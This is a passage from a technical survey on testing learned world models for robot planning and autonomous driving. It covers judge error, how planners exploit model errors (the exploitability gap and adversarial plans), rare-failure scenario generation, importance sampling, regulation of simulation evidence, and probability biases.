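A simulated attempt leaves no real cube to check, so a person or a model has to judge from the generated video whether it succeeded. Ma and colleagues had three people label both the real and the simulated attempts. Wang and colleagues used a vision-language model for their main experiment and people for a second one. In WorldGym's released code, the judge receives only frames 0, 20 and 40, so it could miss a cube that jumps into the gripper between those frames. Like WorldGym, *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes a majority vote of five judgments. This removes some random error, but a judge that misreads a certain kind of scene may do so all five times.

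Suppose a judge passes 15% of failed attempts and rejects 5% of successful ones. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time then scores 31%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 79%. The ranking is still correct, but the weak policy looks much better than it is. The fitted line for ProWorld shows the same pattern. A perfect world model would produce that line if its judge passed 10.5% of failures and rejected 7.5% of successes. The judge's errors probably don't explain all of the overrating, because adding failed grasps to the world model's training reduced it.

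A judge can reverse the ranking of two policies if its error rates differ between them. Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time and policy B 55%. If A's failures tend to end with the gripper resting near the object, the judge might mistake 20% of them for successes, but only 5% of B's. If it also recognizes every real success, A scores 60% and B about 57%. Testers can check for this by giving the judge real recordings with known outcomes and counting its errors separately for each policy.

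As a workable compromise, Zhang and colleagues had two AI models label every video and a human expert decide the cases where the models disagreed. The models agreed on 90.1% of the videos, and people who audited a random sample of those labels agreed with 97% of them. A later section returns to the biases of model judges.

### The right success rate for the wrong reasons

Two policies that each fail 40% of the time may need different fixes, so Zhang and colleagues compared how policies fail in a world model and in reality. They divided each task into stages, such as reaching, grasping and placing, and recorded the stage at which each attempt failed. The model with the best success-rate correlation, 0.60, had a failure-stage correlation of 0.05. Repeated runs in the reference simulator gave a failure-stage correlation of 0.90, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

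On a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In simulations by the world model DreamDojo, these rates were 6% and 46%. An engineer who trusted the model would work on placing, even though grasping was the main problem. PiL-World's results suggest a similar problem. In its block-stacking rollouts, the first obvious impossibility, such as a vanishing object, appeared 43% of the way through on average, although the final success rate was off by only 17 percentage points.

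The same benchmark tests whether a model predicts when a small change in the scene will make a policy fail. The researchers looked for neighbouring conditions, such as two positions of a mug, between which the real success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs, then measured the real success rates again with new random seeds so that the optimizer's curse wouldn't inflate the differences. Across the seven models and 60 pairs, 400 of the 420 predicted changes were too small.

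In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. The best models correctly predicted whether success would rise or fall for 69% of position changes, 59% of rotations and 76% of size changes. These figures slightly understate the models' accuracy because ties counted as wrong. Still, a developer who relied on the models would think the policies more robust than they are.

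### Policies trained inside the model

All this evidence concerns policies chosen before the test. It doesn't extend to a policy optimised inside the world model, because optimisation changes which of the model's errors matter.

A world model might wrongly show one kind of missed grasp as a success. If five ordinary policies miss in that way on 3% of attempts, the error adds at most 3 percentage points to any of their scores and hardly affects the ranking. But if a sixth policy is trained inside the model, and the faulty grasp is easier than a real one, training will favour it, and the policy may use it on 90% of attempts. The model then ranks this policy first, even though at least 90% of its attempts would fail on a real robot. The correlation measured on the first five policies was accurate, but none of them relied on the faulty grasp.

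*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives the same warning about controllers that visit new states or exploit a flaw in the model. In *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them.

*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tests optimisation separately. It trains a policy inside each frozen world model, then evaluates that policy in the conventional simulator the model was meant to imitate. *World-Gymnast* also trains policies in a generated world, then runs them on real robot arms.

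A planner needs this kind of test even if nobody trains a policy, because every search optimises against the world model again.

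## Testing the plans that the planner selects

Suppose a world model is wrong about one random plan in a thousand, and whenever it is wrong it predicts success. A test on random plans would put its accuracy at 99.9%, but a search through 9,000 random plans would include about nine that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. If these score better than the plans that work, the planner will execute one of them almost every time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a model that never misranks anything is nearly impossible on large sets of policies, so testers have to run the search and execute the plan it returns.

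### Measuring the exploitability gap

Yu and colleagues write the exploitability gap, the predicted value of an optimised plan or policy minus its real value, as

$$\text{XGap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is whatever the optimiser returned. They pair it with the policy lift, $J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{base}})$, which is the real improvement over a baseline such as the controller already in use. A tester can measure both as follows:

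1. Fix the search method, the number of samples and the number of rounds in advance, since the gap depends on all three.
2. Pick starting positions and goals that nobody used for tuning.
3. Run the search on each problem and record the value it predicts for the selected plan.
4. Execute that plan in the trusted environment from the same start.
5. Run the baseline on the same problems, both in the world model and in the trusted environment.
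6. Average the differences and report confidence intervals.

Yu and colleagues need the baseline's real results only for the lift. Running it in the world model as well helps to interpret the gap. Here is an invented example:

| | Predicted success | Real success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Planner | 95% | 55% | 40 points |

The planner improves on the baseline by only 5 points. The model's predictions are 10 points too high even for the baseline, but the other 30 points of the planner's gap between predicted and actual scores appear only after optimisation. Some of those 30 points come from the ordinary optimizer's curse.

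For real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest at least checking whether the plans with the highest predicted scores succeed when executed, and running only the plans that seem safe. This restriction is sensible, but it could make the gap look too small if the model is most wrong about the dangerous plans.

Planners that minimise a latent distance don't predict a reward, so testers instead apply the planner's cost formula to the image recorded after the robot acts and compare the result with the predicted cost. A planner that replans already calculates costs of this kind. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) flags a failed episode when the cost at the start of the second search is more than five times the cost predicted at the end of the first. Because both costs come from the same encoder, a fault in the encoder can distort both, so testers should also record whether the task succeeded.

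*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns over 30 test episodes of a task that involves swinging up a two-link pendulum. It attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

### Early examples of exploitation

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent inside a learned copy of a video game. In the game, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the copy from firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving.

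A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

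The two agents with nearly perfect imagined scores did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which score 210. The gap was smallest at 1.30, but the real score wasn't highest there, which is a good reason to report the lift alongside the gap.

However, the huge gap at 0.10 isn't clear evidence of exploitation. At that temperature, the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so almost any policy would score high. The random policy's score in the learned game would have tested this, but the results don't include it.

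A year later, in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. They tracked a plan's predicted and real returns (total rewards) as the search refined it. The two agreed for a pole balanced on a cart, a task with one control. For a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, the real return fell while the predicted return stayed high. The problem was worse with Adam, an optimiser that follows the model's gradients, than with the cross-entropy method. Even with 300 episodes of training data, planning with Adam failed completely on the runner, while the cross-entropy method averaged a return of 10,955.

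A better optimiser can therefore make a planner worse, and a gap measured with one search method may be different with another. Boney and colleagues also point out that replanning can make the problem worse. Each search usually starts from the previous solution, so the plan goes through many more rounds of optimisation than the settings specify.

A planner can select an unsafe plan even when the controls are simple and its model has plenty of training data. In one experiment, a model of a simulated chemical reactor with three valves was trained on about half a million steps, then used to optimise a plan for the next 30 hours. The plan switched the valves abruptly and drove the pressure past its limit.

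### Executing the plan after every round

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) turned this kind of observation into a test in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. The title refers to images that fool a classifier, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that they optimised until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. Planning with a latent world model is a similar search over actions instead of pixels. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed.

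The test runs the planner once on each problem and executes its current plan after every round, always from the original starting position. Among the problems solved by the plan from at least one round, the adversarial rate is the share that the final plan fails.

On 148 problems from Wall, DINO-WM's version of the door task, the cross-entropy method's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search. It fell to 39% after the usual 30 rounds and to 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the median true cost rose after round 11. For 122 of the problems, at least one round produced a successful plan, but the final plan failed on 64 of those, so the adversarial rate was 52%.

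With LeWorldModel, the success rate fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on the two-room task.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

The adversarial rate probably includes some losses that happen by chance. A plan that barely reaches the goal may switch between success and failure as the search adjusts it, and the test counts any such loss. Tian and colleagues note that the failing plan had the lower predicted cost on every problem where they could compare it with the successful one, but chance losses would show the same pattern because a search nearly always lowers the predicted cost. The rise in true cost on Wall is better evidence. So are the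 two combinations that lost no problems, since they show that the search doesn't have to lose solutions.

A benchmark that allows replanning can hide this decline. The released settings for Wall stop each search after ten rounds, just before the plans get worse, and let the robot plan again. With two plans per problem, the ordinary planner reached 88%.

### Why the model's own numbers don't help

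Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could detect adversarial plans before execution. On problems that the search had solved at some round, they used AUROC to measure how well each score separated later plans that still worked from those that had stopped working. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
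| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The search has already pushed every surviving plan towards a low predicted cost, so the predicted cost no longer distinguishes good plans from bad ones. The predicted end states also look normal. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real frame would be.

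The warning signals from Hansen and Wang's hallucination study did well on held-out sequences, but nobody had selected those sequences for predicted success. Tian and colleagues didn't test those signals, so it is still unclear whether the signals would work on optimised plans.

Limiting the actions to the range seen in training helped on Wall but not on Cube. On Wall, it cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 64% to 61%. The remaining adversarial plans combine ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

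### The round-trip check

The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose compares a plan's actions with the future the model predicts for them. Suppose a plan commands the dot to move 10 cm to the right, but the model predicts that it will end up only 5 cm further right. If such a shift in the recordings came from 5 cm commands, the prediction doesn't fit the plan. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take pairs of consecutive encoded frames from the world model's training data. In these models, consecutive frames are five actions apart.
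2. Train a small network, $g$, to infer the sum of those five actions from the two frames.
3. During planning, run each candidate through the world model as usual, which gives a chain of predicted states.
4. Apply $g$ to each pair of neighbouring predicted states, and compare the sum it infers with the sum in the plan.
5. Add a penalty for the mismatch to the plan's cost, and rank the candidates by the total.

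In symbols, the mismatch $r$ and the new cost $\tilde c$ are

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\|g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\|^2, \qquad \tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

Here $H$ is the number of five-action blocks, $\hat z_t$ is a predicted state, $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $t$, and $\hat c$ is the original predicted cost. The ratio of spreads, σ, across the current candidates puts the penalty on the same scale as the cost. The weight β is the only setting to tune, and Tian and colleagues chose it using about 50 separate problems per task.

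The network infers only the sum of the actions because two frames don't determine the order of the actions between them. Moving right and then up leads to the same place as moving up and then right. On the two-room task, a network recovered the sums accurately ($R^2$ of 0.96) but predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average would. Penalising mismatches in individual actions raised success on Wall to 64%, while penalising mismatches in sums raised it to 76%.

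The table gives results without replanning. MPPI is a related search that averages all the samples, weighted by cost, instead of keeping only the best 30. JEPA-WM is a third latent world model.

| World model and task | Search | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
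| LeWorldModel, two-jointed arm | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, block pushing | Cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | Cross-entropy | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
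| JEPA-WM, block pushing | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, block pushing | Cross-entropy | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, maze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check mostly helped planners with high adversarial rates. It brought no significant gain to the six planners with low rates, and success fell in five of them. A developer should therefore measure the rate first and not add the check if the rate is low.

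With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 70% to 81%. On Wall it made almost no difference (88% and 89%), since replanning had already recovered most of the failures. Training the network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and using it added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time, respectively.

To see why the check works, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from a single round on Wall. At round 10 of the ordinary search, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the search was choosing candidates largely because of errors in the model's predictions. With the check, 80% still carried over at round 20.

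Simpler remedies did less well on Wall. Stopping at the best round gave 56%, and tripling the number of samples gave 45%. Penalising disagreement among five predictors, which a later section covers, gave 61%.

### A labelling error in the training data

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the released data. In the images, the dot moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The world model learned both, so it predicted only half of the actual change in position for each action. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

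The model's validation loss looked normal, presumably because the validation data contained the same mistake as the training data. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 42% success on a set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the corrected labels. Executing selected plans can thus help a developer find an error in the data that held-out accuracy doesn't reveal.

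It also makes the main result less general. Four of the seven planners with high adversarial rates were tested on Wall, and the largest improvements came from that task. A labelling error in the Wall data can't explain the losses on Cube or with the two-jointed arm, but the losses on Cube were much smaller.

### Whether a stronger search could defeat the check

The round-trip check is another learned network, and the planner optimises against both it and the world model. A plan that exploits errors in both gets a low total cost, and a stronger search is more likely to find one. Boney and colleagues raised this concern in 2019 about any network meant to stop a planner from exploiting its world model's errors.

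The results already show a hint of this. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall from 30 rounds to 60, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, still far above the 28% without the check. On Cube, success rose slightly, from 79% to 82%. But they tested only two search methods, both based on random sampling. A planner that follows gradients through the checking network would be a harder test, given how badly Adam did on the simulated runner.

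The paper is also a preprint, and all its tasks are small simulations. The check suits tasks where the actions in a block add up, such as moving a dot. Torques on a jointed arm don't add up this way, which may be why success on the arm task rose by only 4 points.

### When the search misses a good plan

A plan can fail because the search exploited the model or because the search never tried a plan that works. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by scoring a known solution, such as the recorded actions that produced the goal image, with the planner's own cost function. If the known solution scores better than every candidate the search tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the scoring is at fault, because the model ranks a failing plan at least as high as one that works.

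With DINO-WM, the ordinary search failed on 20 of 64 block-pushing problems. In 17 of those failures, the known solution scored better than all 900 recorded candidates. This fits the low adversarial rates that Tian and colleagues found for block pushing.

On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the search's candidates. The cost formula itself was sound, since it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the frames the robot actually reached. The AUROC fell to 0.54 when the formula was applied to predicted frames. Averaging 30 similar demonstrations without using the world model solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model was used to choose among the demonstrations.

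Jia and colleagues classify 19 of 25 failures on Wall as missed solutions. This and the other group's finding of adversarial plans on Wall can both be true, because a bad plan may have a low predicted cost while a solution the planner never tried has an even lower one. The two groups may also have used different trained versions of the model.

Developers can use this distinction to decide whether to search more. Jia and colleagues found that a search four times larger reduced the true cost only where the failures came from missed solutions, and the reduction was clear only for DINO-WM. The diagnosis can also change even when the task stays the same. When they stored the block-pushing models at lower numerical precision, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs, most failures became scoring failures. A developer who compresses a model after testing it therefore needs to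 test its selected plans again.

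## Generating scenarios that reach rare failures

Executing a planner's selected plans exposes only the faults that arise in the situations the tester chose. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its planner takes half a second to react. The car stops within 35 metres on a dry road, where it brakes at 8 m/s², but needs 60 metres on a wet road, where it brakes at 4 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the car stops in time on the dry road but hits them at about 45 km/h on the wet one.

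The planner depends on scenarios as much as the test does. If a pedestrian stays on the pavement in every future the planner simulates, slowing down early only delays the car, so the planner will rank keeping its speed first. It will pass a test that simulates only dry roads, where the car can still brake in time if the pedestrian steps out. Neither more search by the planner nor more runs of the same test scenarios will reveal the problem.

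### How many uneventful trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and $n$ independent trials pass without a failure. The chance of that is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

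Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 uneventful trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, it would have to drive these distances without a single such event:

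| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and this is the easier case because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far.

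Fleets have grown a lot since then, and Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the rule of three would only put the death rate below about 1.5 per 100 million miles, an upper limit that is still above the human figure. The rule also holds only if the system stays the same throughout, but developers keep updating the software.

A developer could easily simulate 275 million miles, but the bound would apply only to the mix of situations in the simulator. If one real drive in ten is on a wet road and no simulated drive is, the result gives no information about those wet-road drives.

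### Replaying records and varying them

The simplest source of scenarios is a log of real traffic. If the tester draws situations from it at random, the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate on the road, provided the simulator is accurate and the other drivers in it react realistically. But crashes are so rare that, at the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a tester would have to replay over half a million miles for each one.

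Testers can create many scenarios from one recording of another car cutting in by varying the gap, the two cars' speeds, the braking and the road's grip. Testing ten values for each of these five parameters takes 100,000 runs, which is feasible in a fast simulator, but ten parameters would take ten billion. A coarse grid can also miss failures that occur only in a narrow range, such as when the gap is just short enough to be dangerous but too long to trigger emergency braking.

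The share of combinations that fail isn't a failure rate. If 4% of the grid ends in a crash, but all of those cases need a driver to brake as hard as possible on an empty motorway, the real rate may be tiny.

### Searching for the most likely failure

A search can concentrate on dangerous scenarios instead of covering all possible ones. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system, searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. The search controls everything the system under test doesn't, such as sensor errors and the behaviour of other agents. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

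Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the search ranks a more probable route to a crash above a less probable one. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if the pedestrian suddenly sprints, which has a one-in-a-million chance, or if the sensors misjudge the pedestrian's position three times in a row. If each misjudgment has a one-in-50 chance, the second route has a chance of one in 125,000, which makes it eight times as likely as the first. An engineer can probably also do something about it.

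In 2019, Anthony Corso and colleagues reported that the method tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search. This kind of search also doesn't produce a failure rate, and if it finds no failures, the reason may be that the search was weak. The 2025 work on adaptive search over crash-derived scenarios, mentioned in an earlier section, starts from real crashes instead of an empty road, so at least the starting point has happened once.

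### Getting a rate from deliberately dangerous tests

Importance sampling recovers a rate. The tester makes dangerous situations far more common than they are, then counts each resulting crash for less:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{crash}_i], \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often scenario $x$ occurs on the road and $q(x)$ is how often the tester simulates it. The arithmetic is the same as for reweighting logged actions, but here the tester chooses $q$.

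Suppose 10% of drives are on wet roads, and a pedestrian steps out late on one drive in 1,000, whatever the weather. The tester raises both shares to 50% and simulates 4,000 drives, which happen to divide evenly:

| Situation | Share on the road | Share in the test | Weight | Crashes in 1,000 drives | Contribution per million drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, steps out | 0.01% | 25% | 0.0004 | 200 | 20 |
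| Dry, steps out | 0.09% | 25% | 0.0036 | 10 | 9 |
| Wet, stays put | 9.99% | 25% | 0.3996 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, stays put | 89.91% | 25% | 3.5964 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 29 crashes per million drives, with a standard error of about 3. Without the weights, the tester would have reported that 5% of drives end in a crash. Reaching the same precision by random sampling from real traffic would have taken about 2.9 million drives, over 700 times as many as this method used.

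That saving from importance sampling depends on the tester already knowing roughly where the danger is, and the standard error doesn't reflect this assumption. The test found no crashes on dry roads where the pedestrian stayed put, but it tried only 1,000 such drives. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such drives could end in a crash. Since they make up 90% of real driving, that would add about 2,700 crashes per million drives. A single crash in that row would have raised the estimate from 29 to about 930 per million. If a planner fails somewhere unexpected, say because a shadow looks like a wall, the estimate can be very precise but far too low.

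In a real drive, other road users make hundreds of decisions, and if the tester alters all of them, the weights multiply as they do for long logged episodes. Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) with simulated drivers that nearly always behave like recorded drivers and deviate only when a dangerous move could matter. A learning algorithm chooses those moves. Most moments of driving contain no danger and teach the algorithm nothing, so Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data and joined the rest together.

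They then drove a real automated car on physical test tracks while feeding it the simulated traffic. They estimate that the method speeds up evaluation by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. However, the result is unbiased only if their model of ordinary driving is accurate. If people tailgate twice as often as the model assumes, the weights on tailgating crashes are too small. In 2025, researchers from the same group released TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator meant to estimate crash rates and uncover unfamiliar kinds of unsafe events.

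### Scenarios from a generative model

All these methods rearrange elements that somebody supplied, whereas a generative model can add new ones. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. It produces camera images and lidar data (the distances that a car's laser sensors measure). Engineers can change the car's own driving, to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also move the other road users, the traffic lights or the road itself, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant.

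A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that older simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect". According to Waymo, simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene also break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, while the generative model fills in areas the cameras did not record.

But the model is guessing at what it fills in, and its guesses are hardest to check in rare scenes, where they are most useful. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data from what it had learned. Simulated lidar of a busy street can be compared with plenty of real recordings, but there are presumably none of a tornado. Waymo's announcement includes many simulated clips but doesn't report how closely they match reality or how many simulated failures turned out to be real. The company considers simulations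 converted from real dashcam footage the most realistic, which makes sense because at least the scenes existed.

A written prompt also doesn't specify how probable its scenario is. Nobody knows $p(x)$ for an elephant on the road, so a crash with one can't be weighted and included in an estimated crash rate. The scenario can still show that a failure is possible, which may be reason enough to fix it.

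### When the generator itself is wrong

A learned generator can mislead a tester by producing a crash that couldn't happen, for instance because a cyclist appears from nowhere, or by being unable to produce some crashes that do happen.

False crashes can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the planner would really crash in ten of a million scenarios, and the simulator wrongly shows a crash in one of every 1,000. The tester then has about 1,000 false crashes mixed with ten real ones. A failure search makes this worse because it selects scenarios that lead to a crash, including those where the simulator is wrong. This is model exploitation in reverse, since the errors it selects make the planner look bad.

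Crashes that the generator misses do more harm because they leave nothing to investigate. If the training footage contains no black ice, the generator may show every shiny road as wet, no matter how many samples are drawn. Hansen and Wang's work on hallucination suggests that such gaps are most likely where training data are sparse, as they are for rare accidents.

The problem is worse if the planner's world model and the scenario generator come from the same base model or the same data, because a hazard such as black ice can then be missing from both the planner's predictions and the tests. A tester can look for such gaps by keeping a set of real accidents out of the training data and checking how many the generator can reproduce. This check can only reveal the kinds of gaps that have already led to a recorded accident, but a generator that misses a quarter of the known accidents is unlikely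 to do better on unknown ones.

### Confirming what a search found

The tester can start with the easiest check, which is to rerun the scenario with different random numbers and see whether the crash persists. Simple physics eliminates many artefacts, such as a pedestrian who goes from standing still to 6 metres per second in a fifth of a second, which is three times the acceleration of a falling stone. The tester can then replay the same movements in a conventional physics simulator, without the generative model, and search a database of real accidents for something similar. If the failure passes these checks, the tester can stage it on a track with a dummy pedestrian, or with simulated traffic as Feng and colleagues did.

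Testers can stage a wrong-way lorry on a test track much more easily than a tornado. When they cannot stage a scene, they may still be able to confirm the part that matters, for example by checking that the car brakes for a large object of unfamiliar shape.

Confirming simulated crashes in the trusted environment also improves the estimated crash rate. If the tester picks 40 simulated crashes at random, in proportion to their weights, and 30 turn out to be genuine, the estimate should fall by about a quarter. To find missed crashes, the tester has to recheck scenarios that passed. Even if 300 of them all pass again in the trusted environment, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of the rest could still be failures, or 10,000 in a million.

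### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

Regulators now have to decide when to trust such results. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet "strict credibility criteria", and manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars after deployment.

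The rules exist in two legal forms. One is a UN regulation, listed as No. 185 by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. It falls under a 1958 agreement that allows a car made in one member country to be sold in the others without further controls, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. One authority's lenient view of a simulator could therefore affect all of them. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and has no such mutual recognition.

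Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM gives "roughly one month" after adoption, while the secretary of the UN working party behind the proposal told AFP that he expected January 2027. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the testing-software company Foretellix, also gives January 2027 for Regulation 185, so that date seems more likely. The rules don't apply automatically in the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), by the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, says that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the rules, and may conclude that it can't. The title of a blog post by the simulation company rFpro, *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, is therefore premature for American manufacturers.

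rFpro's summary of the draft is still useful. Manufacturers would have to describe what each simulation tool is suitable for, along with its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They would also have to estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. These requirements fit a conventional simulator well. An engineer can estimate the numerical error of a physics calculation by halving the time step and seeing how much the answer changes. A video generator has no obvious equivalent, and it is hard to state the limits of a model trained on an enormous and varied set of videos. The comparison with real results carries over best, but for rare events there may be little to compare with.

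Much of the detail is unsettled. A guidance document for the new rules was still under review in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a May workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. Points still needing agreement after the workshop included uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels. In October, ISO (2026), the international standards body, published a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments in open and closed loop. The scheme does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, so a developer with a learned generator will need another way to validate it.

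### Why detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are

People still choose many of the scenarios and estimate how common they are, and their judgment has a well-documented bias called the conjunction fallacy. They often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, although P(A and B) is never higher than P(A). Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed this with professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension of relations. The second event is a special case of the first, but the average estimate for it was more than three times higher (0.47% against 0.14%).

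A detail that supplies a reason makes a story easier to believe. People writing a test plan would therefore favour a scenario with a vivid chain of causes over a plain entry such as "the car ahead stops for an unknown reason". But if a chain has five steps that each have an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is only 33%.

Scenario planning, which is meant to open people's minds, can also distort their probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of political forecasters, Philip Tetlock found that when experts worked through many detailed futures, they raised the probability of each one until the total exceeded 100%. Flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were more prone to this than dogmatic ones.

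People give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with several major causes removed. The participants should have moved all the probability of the removed causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. A team that reviews a long list of generated scenarios could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the list is nearly complete.

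In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people committed the fallacy when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. So it is probably better to ask reviewers how many of 10,000 drives would include a given event than how likely the event is.

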